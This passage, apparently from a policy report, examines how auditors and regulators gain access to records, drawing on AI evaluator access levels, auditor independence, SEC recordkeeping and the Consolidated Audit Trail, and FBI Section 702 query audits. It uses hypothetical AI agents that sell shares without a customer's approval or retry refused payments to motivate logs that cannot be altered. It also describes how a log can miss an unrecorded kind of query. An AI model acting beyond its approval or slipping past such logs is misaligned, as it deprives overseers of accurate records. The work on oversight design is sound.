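An auditor's accreditation may cover skills other than reading agents' logs. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in July 2025, sets requirements for organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, meaning their policies, responsibilities and internal reviews for AI. A national accreditation body checks the certifier against ISO/IEC 42006, and the certifier checks the company against ISO/IEC 42001.

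Such a certifier could confirm that Ana's travel company has a procedure for reviewing refused payments and that somebody signs the reviews. It might do this without reconstructing any bookings. The certificate would be useful, since a company with no procedure probably misses more errors, but Ana could not learn from it whether the agent buys the tickets that customers ask for.

A certificate would be more informative if it also stated how much access the auditor had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to clarify the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without explaining what that means in practice.

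| Level | Access to the model | Information from the company | Suitable for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning | Minimal, such as a list of safeguards and of the types of incident it tracks | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internal signals and retrain the model on chosen data | Substantial, such as test methods and the thresholds at which filters act | A significant jump in abilities |
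| AL3 | Inspect and change the model's internal state | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

Higher access levels reduce the chance that an evaluator misses a dangerous ability, but they also make leaks more damaging. An evaluator at AL2 could work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

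A lack of time can limit what an evaluator can do at any level. The Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the British government's testers had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators can usually find only obvious weaknesses in that time.

These levels suit tests of a model better than investigations of what agents did. Transcripts are listed only under comprehensive information, and they record the company's own attempts to provoke bad behaviour. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts of agents at work but could not prompt the main model involved. They would rank high for access to information but lowest for access to the model. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that one form of access does not appear to replace another, which is a good reason for a certificate to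 report each form separately.

To reduce the risk of leaks, they suggest accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what the evaluator's role requires, and an audit trail of the files each evaluator opened. All three protect the company rather than the evaluator.

AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of leading AI companies, classifies audits by how much confidence they can justify. Its paper *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four assurance levels, from an audit of a system over a limited period to continuous checking that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the first level as a baseline for all developers of the most advanced AI, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. For log access, the upper levels imply a second record that the company cannot alter.

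### Who pays

Anthropic's draft would let companies pay their evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. That rules out the crudest kind of bribe, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has to please the company that awards it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted in a comment quoted by Hashim that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price".

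A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat supports this prediction. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment, in which researchers changed this arrangement for about half of 473 factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the result does not show how much payment alone mattered.

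A similar fund for AI would collect a fee from each developer, and a public body would choose the auditor. This would be harder to run than a fund for factory inspections, which many firms can carry out. Only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and some of them already work closely with one developer.

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to undergo yearly audits. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audit in the twelve months before or after it, and may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. These rules reduce how much an auditor can earn by pleasing a client, though the ten-year limit still allows a long relationship.

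An auditor that refuses payment from the companies it audits, as METR does, still depends on them for access. It also relies on donors, who may lose interest, and a charity cannot easily audit every large developer every year.

### Whether to license auditors

The case for requiring a licence is stronger for people who read logs than for people who test models. Others may be able to check a tester's report by repeating the tests, but a careless or dishonest reader of logs can expose customers' secrets, and nobody can undo that. An auditor who breaks a confidentiality agreement with Google may lose only that client, whereas a regulator could stop the auditor from working for any client by withdrawing its licence.

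The main objection is that there are few auditors. The people who best understand how agents misbehave have often worked at AI companies or depend on them for access to models. If the Under Secretary required complete independence from the industry, the licensed auditors might be accountants with no experience reading transcripts. METR might have trouble qualifying, since it uses free credits from the companies.

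Licensing could also increase developers' influence over auditors. If five organisations held licences and developers could choose among them, each organisation would know that a harsh report might send its client to one of the other four. Developers could still prefer the most lenient auditor that passed the regulator's test, so licensing works better if someone other than the developer assigns the auditor.

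Andrew Freedman, co-founder of Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, instead called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" who are accountable for real-world results, in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The FRONTIER Act's rule on revoking licences follows this idea. But catastrophes are rare, so an incompetent verifier could work for years before an event exposed it, and that event might be the catastrophe the audit was supposed to prevent.

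Others doubt that a market is needed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that, because there are about five leading developers, government-run assessments could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. This is a good argument if the government can hire enough evaluators and protect them from political pressure. It is weaker for the thousands of companies that only use agents, such as Ana's travel company, because a government is unlikely to inspect them one by one.

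Approving each project separately, as the EU does for researchers, would let anyone who met the tests apply, but it is too slow for emergencies. METR and Redwood began reading OpenAI's transcripts the day after METR agreed terms. If they had needed 80 working days for approval, they would have started in mid-November, almost three months after they published. Auditors who respond to incidents need to hold a licence already and get a quick decision on which records they may open. Project-by-project approval suits slower research, such as Elena's.

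The timing of any American law will also affect who gets licences. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. By then, the auditors that the six companies choose this December will have had at least half a year of paid experience inside those companies. That experience would help the auditors show their competence, but the Under Secretary would have to decide whether it also made them less independent.

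## How US securities regulators reach trading firms' records

Licensing auditors does not make companies hand over their logs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, can get records from unwilling firms in two ways. Under Rule 17a-4, each brokerage firm keeps its own records, but a named person must promise that regulators will get them even if the firm does not cooperate. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a single database of stock and options orders that regulators search without asking the firms.

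### Keeping records that someone might want to change

Rule 17a-4 requires brokerage firms to keep business communications for three years and some accounting records for six, whereas the EU AI Act's minimum for agents' logs is six months. A firm that keeps these records electronically can use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase until the period ends. Since January 2023 it has also been able to use a system that allows changes but keeps a complete history of them. The history must show each change or deletion, when it happened and, if a person made it, who they were, so that regulators can recreate the original.

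The SEC calls this history an "audit trail", but it covers only changes to a record, which is much less than an investigator of AI agents needs from an audit trail. Under SEC staff guidance, a firm choosing this option must still meet the rule's other requirements for electronic systems and for producing records on request.

Suppose a brokerage firm's AI agent sells 500 of a customer's shares at 10:02 without her approval, and a manager later tries to edit the log to show that the customer approved the sale at 10:01. Unalterable storage would only let the manager add a second entry after the first, while a system with a change history would accept the edit but keep the original entry and the manager's name.

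The change history is easier to build into software that a firm uses every day, but also easier to defeat, because it works only if the software records every edit, including those by its administrators. Neither option helps if the agent's software recorded a false approval in the first place, as Dai and colleagues' test of a sealed record showed.

The rule also does not require the history to show who read a record. If an employee of the Chicago firm looks up a neighbour's trades and changes nothing, the system need not record it. Once regulators have taken copies, any record of their searches would be on their own computers.

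### Someone who can open the files

A firm under investigation might stall, or it might have gone bankrupt and lost the staff who ran its computers. A court order takes time and is of little use if nobody left at the firm can find or decrypt the files.

Firms therefore have to file a signed promise with the body that examines them. According to FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), the signer used to be an independent third party, who promised to supply the records promptly and to give regulators access if the firm failed to. A firm can now have one of its own executives sign instead. The SEC's release in the Federal Register (2022) defines this designated executive officer as a senior manager who can provide the records directly or through a specialist on their staff.

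This arrangement gives regulators a person to contact who can access the firm's records. The firm cannot claim that the records are technically inaccessible, because it has told regulators who can access them. A signer who refuses to provide them also breaks a personal promise, which is harder to do than leaving the company's lawyers to send another letter.

Naming a person with working access to the records would help with AI agents too. In the Belgian recruitment case, the software company and the supermarket chain could each say that the other controlled the logs. If each had named such a person, the authority could have asked both people to open the files and seen who succeeded. Rule 17a-4 deals with a similar problem by requiring outside companies that keep a brokerage firm's records to give their own written undertakings.

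The risk is that the signer can now open everything, including every customer's records, and so could a thief who stole the signer's credentials. Using an independent third party adds another company that attackers can break into. An executive avoids that problem but is paid by the firm, may warn colleagues about an investigation, and might be its target. If the executive at the Chicago firm had told the manager to edit the log, the SEC would be relying on the executive to expose tampering that the executive had ordered.

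Firms can reduce the danger by giving the signer read-only access, requiring a second person to unlock it, and sending a record of each use to someone the signer does not control. Regulators should also test the access periodically, because credentials can expire.

### When an agent's work becomes a record

In August 2026, neither the SEC nor FINRA had rules on keeping records made by AI, according to PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Lawyers and compliance executives on an industry panel said existing rules generally apply whether a person or an AI system did the work. FINRA made generative AI a separate topic in its 2026 oversight report.

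Applying the existing rules settles the easy cases. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), in *AI compliance*, discuss the harder ones and conclude that the answer usually depends on how a firm uses the output. Applied to the Chicago firm, their reasoning gives something like this:

| What the agent produces | Does the firm have to keep it? |
| --- | --- |
| An order to sell a customer's shares | Yes, as it would for a human broker's order |
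| Chat messages to the customer | Yes, FINRA treats a chatbot's messages to the public as communications |
| A check that the sale suits the customer | Probably, if the firm relies on it to show compliance |
| A draft letter that an employee rewrites and saves elsewhere | Possibly not |
| An employee's questions to the agent | Unclear, because they resemble both messages and web searches |
| Written reasoning and refused tool calls | Unclear, unless the firm uses them as evidence of supervision |

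The last row matters most to an investigator because the agent's reasoning and refused calls might show that it first tried to sell 5,000 shares, while the order shows only the 500 it sold. Recordkeeping rules developed around finished documents and messages, which don't include an agent's intermediate steps.

Diana and colleagues report that many firms are accepting more risk than usual because their lawyers do not want to hold up the use of AI. Some firms keep the output of AI office assistants for longer in the software that produced it, without moving it to an unalterable archive, so that they have something to show a regulator. This is a sensible stopgap. Banning the tools to avoid the problem could push staff towards unapproved ones, which would leave the firm with no records.

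Keeping every record would not be enough either. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) describes agents that checked the identities of applicants for a consumer credit product. An internal audit found that the agents' tool calls were logged but that nobody could match them to the applicants' cases. Reviews also found agents using accounts with far wider permissions than their tasks needed, because the company's access system treated every user as an employee with a job description. Such an agent might be able to alter the records of its own work.

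Bank regulators have left a larger gap. Three US bank regulators revised their guidance on managing models in April 2026, but Guda and colleagues note that the revised guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving".

### Searching every order at once

Rule 17a-4 works one firm at a time, so it is poorly suited to catching someone who spreads a scheme across several. For example, a trader might spoof the market by placing large sell orders through one broker, intending to cancel them, so that the price falls and he can buy cheaply through another. The SEC's older system, electronic blue sheets, covers only completed trades, so it would show the purchase but none of the cancelled orders.

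According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), brokers and exchanges report to the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) whenever they receive, route, change, cancel or execute an order. The CAT links the reports on each order under one identifier. Another code stands for the customer, so an investigator can see that the same person placed cancelled orders and made a purchase, without seeing a name.

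The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to create the database in 2012, and they declared it complete in July 2024. It received 154 trillion events that year, or about 610 billion per trading day, which was more than ten times what its designers had expected. The 2025 budget was originally $248 million, compared with a 2016 estimate of about $56 million a year. The 2026 budget is about $156 million. In March 2026 the SEC approved further savings in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026).

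### Who may search, and who sees the searches

Only regulatory staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges may query the CAT, and only for regulatory work. The rules bar private litigants from using it. An exchange may make commercial use of the data it reported itself, but its regulatory staff must not share other exchanges' data with its commercial staff. Each user logs in to an individual account with a password and a second proof of identity, and the user's role determines what the account can access.

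The exchanges and FINRA jointly own the database, and FINRA CAT, a FINRA subsidiary, runs it. Under the plan the SEC approved in 2016, the operator must log the user, the time, the search terms and the delivery of results for each search in the online tool. Every month the operator sends the SEC and each exchange a report on its own staff's use of the database, and the committee that governs the database receives all the reports.

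This arrangement is better than the one for the European Commission's examinations of AI models, because a body outside the SEC holds a record of what the SEC's staff searched for. But the operator belongs to FINRA, which is itself one of the heaviest users of such data. The monthly reports also mainly cover usage and performance, which helps a manager run the database but is not enough to audit for misuse.

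The plan's list of what to log also omits the reason for each search. A reviewer could see that an examiner had looked up one customer forty times, but could not tell from the log whether the examiner had a case open. In its April 2026 release, the SEC was still asking the public which audit procedures would show whether users had behaved properly. It also asked how to stop someone at the SEC or an exchange from monitoring a person out of "personal, competitive, or political animus", and whether AI could help detect misuse. Competitive misuse is a realistic worry because the exchanges compete with one another.

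Downloads weaken the query log further. The plan lets regulators extract data in bulk for their own surveillance software and lets the operator set the maximum download from the online search tool. In 2020 the SEC proposed capping those downloads at 200,000 records per search and moving larger analyses into secure workspaces, but never adopted the proposal. In the 2026 release, the SEC asks whether there should be more rules on how regulators store and track what they download. Without such rules, the central log may show that an exchange downloaded a year of orders in one stock, but only the exchange's own systems would show which customers its staff then looked at.

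### Taking the names out

The CAT's original design would have attached each customer's name, address, date of birth and social security number to their trades. The American Securities Association, a trade group that has led the opposition to the CAT, argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. Its president, Chris Iacovella, called the database "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*).

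The SEC relaxed its requirements for collecting customer details in three steps. In 2020 it let the exchanges stop collecting individuals' social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it let them stop collecting Americans' names, addresses and birth years. In January 2026 it made those changes permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges to delete the customer details they already held.

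Six months later the SEC's inspector general was investigating a leak of the agency's case files. The American Securities Association cited the investigation as proof that personal data was still at risk, according to Randall's *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT* (2026). The leak undermines the argument that investors can trust the SEC with whatever it collects, though it does not show that the CAT is insecure.

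Removing the names only partly protects customers, because the customer code still links one person's trades across brokers. An official who knew when a neighbour had sold shares, and roughly how many, might find that sale and use the code to read the neighbour's other trades.

Investigators still need names eventually, and they now get them through blue sheets or by writing to the brokers. Firms have ten business days to answer a blue-sheet request. One commenter told the SEC that a single answer could contain tens or hundreds of thousands of social security numbers in plain text. The names are now safer from someone who breaks into the CAT, but each request creates a new file to protect.

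However, the delay has a benefit. An investigator who wants a name must ask a broker for it, which leaves a record outside the regulator and gives an official acting out of curiosity time to reconsider.

### The lawsuits and the SEC's plan to take over

Opponents object to both the database and how the SEC pays for it. A proposed class action in Texas, *Davidson v. Atkins*, challenges the SEC's authority to make the exchanges build the database. In February 2026 the judge kept the case on hold until mid-July while the SEC reviewed the system.

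In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 CAT funding model, mainly because the agency had not justified letting exchanges pass their costs on to brokers, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* explains. The SEC then approved a temporary model that splits the cost of each transaction equally between the exchange or FINRA and the brokers for the buyer and the seller. The American Securities Association sued over the funding again in March 2026.

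Brokers resented paying for a system that the exchanges controlled. Each exchange has one vote on the governing committee, so a company that owns several exchanges has several votes. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, blames this structure for insular decisions and large cost overruns.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the database and pay for it with money from Congress. The proposal would repeal the 2012 rule and require exchanges and brokers to report substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a body the SEC chooses. Randall reports expected savings of more than $100 million a year. FINRA, Nasdaq and the trading firm Citadel had supported funding from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the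 present system continues in the meantime.

The takeover would clarify who is responsible for costs and security, but it could leave the SEC holding the log of its own searches. A separate operator would avoid this, and SIFMA has suggested that FINRA CAT could stay on in that role. The operator would be a contractor with the SEC as its only customer, so the SEC would have to let it show the log to someone else, such as the inspector general.

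### Could agents' logs go into one database?

A central store would help a regulator that suspected many travel companies' agents of buying the wrong fares. It could search once instead of writing to hundreds of companies, and none of them would learn what it was looking for. The two arrangements differ in other ways that matter for AI agents:

| | Each firm keeps its own records | One central store |
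| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding a pattern across firms | Slow, because the regulator has to ask each one | One search |
| Secrecy of an investigation | The firm sees the request | The firm sees nothing |
| Chance to object | The firm can contest a request before complying | The firm has already handed over the data |
| Damage from a theft | One firm's records | Every firm's records |
| Record of the regulator's reading | On the regulator's own systems once it has copies | With the operator, until the regulator downloads the data |

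With a central store, nobody outside it knows that a search has taken place, so nobody can object. Customers therefore depend entirely on the query log and its reviewers for protection.

The number of entries would probably not be the obstacle. Ana's booking produced eleven entries, so ten million such bookings a day would produce 110 million. The CAT takes in more than 5,000 times as many on an average trading day. Entries in an agent's transcript can be far longer than a stock order, but the extra storage can be bought.

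Several of the CAT's features would be worth copying. Shared identifiers like the CAT's would let an investigator connect the travel company's log of Ana's payment to the logs of the payment service and the airline, and would prevent the mismatch that Guda and colleagues found. When an order passes between a broker and an exchange, both report it, so there is a second record, which agents' logs usually lack.

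Records also need accurate times. The SEC's November proposal would require firms to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, check them before trading opens and during the day, and keep the results for at least three years. METR and Redwood had no such times for OpenAI's agents and had to estimate them.

The content of agents' logs is much harder to centralise than stock orders. An order has a price, a quantity and a few other standard fields, so the exchanges could remove customers' names by deleting the fields that contained them. Ana mentioned the hospital in the middle of a sentence, so deleting a field wouldn't remove it, and a central store would have the redaction problems that Xu and colleagues found.

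Deciding who must report would also be hard. Brokers have to register with the SEC before they can trade for customers, but almost any business can start using an AI agent at any time. A central store would therefore work much better in an industry where firms already need licenses, such as finance, than across the whole economy.

A mixture of the two systems looks more practical. The central store would hold a few standard fields for each action: the time, the type of action, the amount, the result, and codes for the agent and the customer. Deployers would keep the full transcripts, and each would name someone who could open them. A regulator might notice in the central data that one company's agent often retried a payment soon after a refusal, and then ask that company's designated person for the transcripts. The CAT has worked roughly this way since it stopped collecting names.

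People could use such a store to answer only the questions its designers had foreseen. If it had no field for fare conditions, a search would not show that Ana's ticket was non-refundable.

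## Audits of the FBI's searches under Section 702

In 2026 the SEC was still asking the public how to tell whether people had searched the CAT properly. The US Justice Department has worked on the same problem at the FBI since soon after 2008, when Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. The department's lawyers read logs of the FBI's searches and report violations to a court, and the government has published many of their findings.

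Section 702 lets intelligence agencies require American phone, internet and cloud companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies had almost 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). They may not target Americans under Section 702, but they collect whatever Americans write to the targets, and they may search the stored communications for Americans. Such a search is called a US-person query, and it uses a term likely to identify a US person, such as a name or an e-mail address. ODNI (2026), the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies, defines a US person as a citizen, a permanent resident, or an American company or association.

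### How one search works

Suppose the FBI is investigating a foreign spy who has exchanged e-mails with Laura, an engineer in Ohio, and an analyst wants to search for Laura's address. The analyst must be looking for foreign intelligence, must have specific facts suggesting that the search will find some, and must avoid retrieving anything else unnecessarily. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Querying Practices* (2025), a report by the Justice Department's internal watchdog, describes the procedure:

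1. The analyst completes that year's training.
2. She chooses to include Section 702 data, which the system leaves out by default, and labels Laura's address as a US-person term.
3. She writes down the facts that justify the search.
4. An FBI lawyer approves it. If Laura were a politician or a journalist, the deputy director would have to approve it too.
5. The system logs the search term, the date, the analyst and the justification.
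6. The Justice Department's National Security Division, which is outside the FBI, gets the logs each week and checks the search.
7. If the division finds a violation, it tells Congress and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and the FBI considers disciplining the analyst.

The court has eleven federal judges. It reviews the FBI's search rules every year and can order changes, but it does not approve individual searches like this one.

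Before 2021 an analyst could have searched for Laura with far fewer checks. The FBI and the Justice Department added most of the checks between 2021 and 2023, largely under pressure from the court. In April 2024 Congress wrote many of them into law and added others in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act.

| Control | Before 2021 | Added in 2021–2023 | Under the 2024 act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
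| Training | New guidance and training in 2019 | Compulsory yearly course from 2022 | Legal duty |
| Written justification | From 2019, often a choice from a menu | Free text from autumn 2021, and before the search from September 2023 | Legal duty |
| Approval of batches, which run many terms at once | None | FBI lawyer, from June 2021 for 100 or more searches and from September 2023 for all | Legal duty |
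| Approval of sensitive searches | None | From March 2022, deputy director for politics and the media, lawyer for religion | Legal duty, with no political appointees involved |
| Approval of other US-person searches | None | None | Supervisor or lawyer |
| Query log | Legal duty since 2018 to record US-person terms | Fuller justifications | Term, date, user and justification |
| Justice Department review | Samples | Samples | Every search with a US-person label, within 180 days |
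| Surveillance court | Yearly review of the rules, reports of violations | The same | The same |
| Inspector general | Report in 2012 | None on these searches | Report in 2025 |
| Reports to Congress | Twice a year | The same | Also yearly reports on discipline, and notice of searches for members |
| Discipline | General FBI misconduct rules | Rising penalties for negligence from June 2023 | Penalties also for those who approve bad searches |

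The 2024 act also barred the FBI from searching Section 702 data solely to find evidence of a crime, with narrow exceptions such as threats to life.

### From three million searches to a few thousand

The official counts cover years that run from December to November:

| Year | FBI searches about US persons |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 852,894 |
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
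| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The 2021 peak of about three million searches counts each term in a batch separately, so it is not the number of Americans the FBI investigated. *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022), a law-firm newsletter, attributes about 1.9 million of the terms to batches about potential victims of foreign hackers. The Justice Department reviewed those batches and found that they followed the rules.

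The FBI also changed how it counts searches. It first reported up to 3.4 million for 2021 and about 200,000 for 2022, according to Just Security's *The Truth Behind Section 702 Query Statistics*. The figures in the table are lower because they count each search term only once. Comparing 3.4 million with the 5,518 for 2024 therefore mixes two methods. Searches still fell 99.8% from 2021 to 2024 when both years are counted the same way.

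Much of the fall in searches came from a change to a default setting. Until mid-2021, the FBI's systems included Section 702 data in every search unless the user opted out, so staff sometimes searched intercepted messages without realising it. The FBI then required users to opt in, and the surveillance court could see no other explanation for the steep drop that followed. Witnesses told the DOJ Office of the Inspector General that paperwork and repeated questions from auditors had since discouraged searches, and some had heard colleagues call the penalties "FISA jail". Nobody has measured how much this contributed to the fall, and staff might have skipped some useful searches.

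The number of searches rose by 34% in 2025, which ODNI described as a slight increase. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that about 38% of searches returned any Section 702 data in 2024 and about 28% did in 2025. If those percentages apply to the published totals, roughly 2,100 searches returned data each year, and the increase was in searches that returned none.

### Errors and misuse

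In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's practices violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The FBI and the Justice Department did not even agree on when a search was likely enough to find intelligence. The violations continued. In 2020 and 2021 reviewers found that FBI staff had, without adequate grounds, searched for:

- more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign
- people whom police had arrested during the unrest and protests of summer 2020
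- suspects in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021
- members of Congress.

The Record reported that a court document described about 300,000 improper searches between 2020 and early 2021. Many resulted from the old default or from one bad decision applied to a large batch, and reviewers often blamed staff misunderstanding of the rules. These cases therefore differ from those of the police officers who used Flock's cameras to follow former partners. But a donor whose name an FBI agent searched for in intercepted messages has reason to object whatever the agent's motive.

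Later reviews found far fewer violations of the basic standard for a search:

| Reviewer | Period | Searches reviewed | Share that failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FBI internal auditors | April 2020–March 2021 | Sample of 2,159 | 18% |
| FBI internal auditors | July 2021–March 2022 | Sample of 558 | 4% |
| National Security Division | 2021 | Sample | 9.4% |
| National Security Division | 2022 | Sample | 3.1% |
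| National Security Division | April 2024–April 2025 | All 9,089 with a US-person label | 0.7% |

The two reviewers' rates are not directly comparable, partly because the internal auditors also sampled searches of data from other surveillance. The 9,089 searches include repeats, which the published yearly counts leave out.

In the last of these reviews, 68 searches failed to meet the standard. Analysts had mistyped the search term in 37 cases and forgotten to limit the search, for example to one type of case, in 13. The other 18 lacked enough facts to justify them. A typing error counts as a violation because the analyst has no reason to search for whoever owns the mistyped address. Another 59 searches met the standard but broke a procedural rule, usually because nobody had approved them.

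The division could check every one of these searches partly because there were so few. It could not have done so in 2021, and the court warned in 2023 that the division's samples might have missed serious violations. A small sample can easily miss one employee who looks up an acquaintance.

Full review also depends on the analyst labeling the search correctly. If she marks Laura as a foreigner, the search goes ahead without the lawyer's approval, and reviewers see it only if it falls into a sample. The division found 66 US-person searches among about 11,200 that the FBI had marked as foreign, an error rate of about 0.6%. One employee using outdated guidance made 37 of the errors. Most of the sample came from 18 field offices over two or three months each, so the FBI as a whole almost certainly made more of these errors.

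### A filter that left no record

In August 2024 the National Security Division learned that the FBI's main search system did not record the use of one of its filters as a query. An analyst could open a foreign target's communications, see a list of everyone who had been in contact with that target, and choose a name to bring up that person's messages.

In Laura's case, the analyst could have opened the spy's account, clicked on Laura and read her e-mails. The system would not have required a justification or a lawyer's name, or notified reviewers that the analyst had read them.

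The division told the court promptly but took months to decide that using the filter counted as a query. The FBI switched the filter off in early 2025, changed the system to log each use and prompt users with the usual questions, and later switched it back on. The division could not review past uses because the system had kept no record of them, but it judged that most would probably have met the standard, since the filter only narrowed the results of an earlier search. This is plausible, but a lawful search for the spy does not by itself justify using the filter to single out Laura.

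Just Security concludes that nobody knows the true number of US-person searches in 2024 or 2025. The true compliance rate is also unknown, because the reported rate covers only logged searches. The gap affected only the first months of the 2025 count. Counts for years before 2024 may also be incomplete, since it is unclear when staff began using the filter.

The statute defines a query broadly, as the use of one or more terms to retrieve communications, but the software applied a narrower definition, and the log recorded only searches that met it. The inspector general did not examine individual searches and relied on the division's findings. The division had no access of its own to the system and relied on logs from the FBI, so both could miss the filter even if they did their work well. The division's lawyers sometimes watch staff use the system during office visits, and have found troublesome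 functions that way.

A query log therefore covers only what someone has defined as a query. A reader of an AI agent's audit trail might sort bookings by passenger, or ask a model to summarise one person's trips, without typing a name into a search box. It would be safer to log every record the system shows or passes to a model, however the reader reached it.

### Refusals, penalties and the auditors

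The FBI keeps no record of sensitive searches that its deputy director refuses to approve. Paul Abbate, who held the post until January 2025, said he had turned down several, but the FBI could not supply details. The inspector general recommended recording every request. The FBI replied that this would take extra resources without protecting anyone's privacy, and the inspector general answered that a spreadsheet would be enough. The inspector general has the better argument, because a list of refusals would show which politicians and journalists FBI staff had tried to look up.

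FBI staff rarely face serious penalties. Between June 2023 and November 2024, the FBI decided more than 800 cases under its new disciplinary procedure and found negligence in six. It suspended those six employees' access and retrained them. A second finding of negligence within two years leads to closer supervision, and a third can end an employee's access permanently. The FBI referred one other employee for investigation of possible intentional or reckless misconduct, over unapproved searches about members of media organisations.

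One of the six had labelled an American as a foreigner to read the results without writing a justification. The search itself met the standard, but the mislabelling looks more like evasion than carelessness. An earlier version of the system allowed this by prompting for the justification only after the search.

The FBI's Office of Internal Auditing, which William Barr authorised as attorney general in 2020, also reviews every search with a US-person label. It had three employees and three contractors for national security audits, and more than a dozen posts were empty. In 2025 the FBI moved to place the office inside another division and abolish the post of its director, who resigned. The inspector general wanted the National Security Division to keep checking every US-person search because it is independent of the FBI and has more expertise. The 2024 act required those checks only until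 20 April 2026 at the latest, but the FBI had promised to keep working with the National Security Division on them.

### A reviewer afterwards or a judge beforehand

Officials who defend the present system point out that both searches and errors have fallen. ExecutiveGov, a trade publication, said ODNI's 2025 figures showed that stronger controls had kept the FBI's searches well below earlier levels. The surveillance court wrote in April 2024 that the decline alone suggested less intrusion on Americans' privacy. Some FBI and Justice Department staff worry more that analysts will skip a search and miss a threat.

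The DOJ Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI had carried out all of the 2024 act's search reforms and no longer seemed to be making improper searches on a large scale. But the office had only one year of evidence and would not conclude that the problem was over.

Critics want a judge to approve the search before the FBI reads an American's messages. Just Security argues that internal checks cannot replace a neutral judge, however few searches there are. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that searching the stored data for information about an American is a separate Fourth Amendment event from the original collection. The trial court in that case later ruled the searches unconstitutional because the government had neither a warrant nor a valid exception to the warrant requirement.

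The fall in searches also weakens the government's old argument that warrants would overwhelm the courts. Most proposals would let the FBI first check whether the American it is searching for had been in contact with a target, and require a warrant only to read the messages. Just Security calculates from government statistics that this check would remove between 62% and 98% of applications. At the 2025 level of 7,413 searches, that would leave roughly 150 to 2,800 applications a year.

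Just Security adds that warrants could relieve the staff who fear discipline. If an analyst applied with too little evidence, the judge would refuse the warrant and the analyst would face no further consequences. This is a good point, but warrants don't suit some searches. When foreign hackers attack a power company, the FBI may search for information about the company in order to warn it, with no reason to suspect it of anything. The proposals include exceptions for security needs, so their effect would depend heavily on how Congress worded those exceptions.

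The FBI's record also shows that requiring a court order does not ensure that staff seek one. From 2018 the law required a court order before FBI staff read the results of certain searches made only to find evidence of a crime. By September 2021 the FBI had never applied for one, though the Justice Department had reported several violations. The department had also reported that the FBI made no such searches about Americans in one three-month period, a claim the court said "strains credulity".

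A warrant rule would not have caught the filter either, because an analyst who does not think she is making a query would not ask a judge for permission. It also would not prevent most of the recent errors, since in the typical case the analyst got approval and then mistyped the address. Reviewers found those errors by reading the logs afterwards, but they can't undo an intrusion. They found the search for 19,000 donors only after the FBI had made it. The strongest arrangement would have a judge approve the reading of an American's messages and outside reviewers check what the analyst then did.

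### An expired law still in use

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. Congress had extended it for ten days in April while lawmakers from both parties held out for a warrant requirement (Guariglia, *Keep Pushing*, 2026). Another attempt at a temporary extension failed in June (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026).

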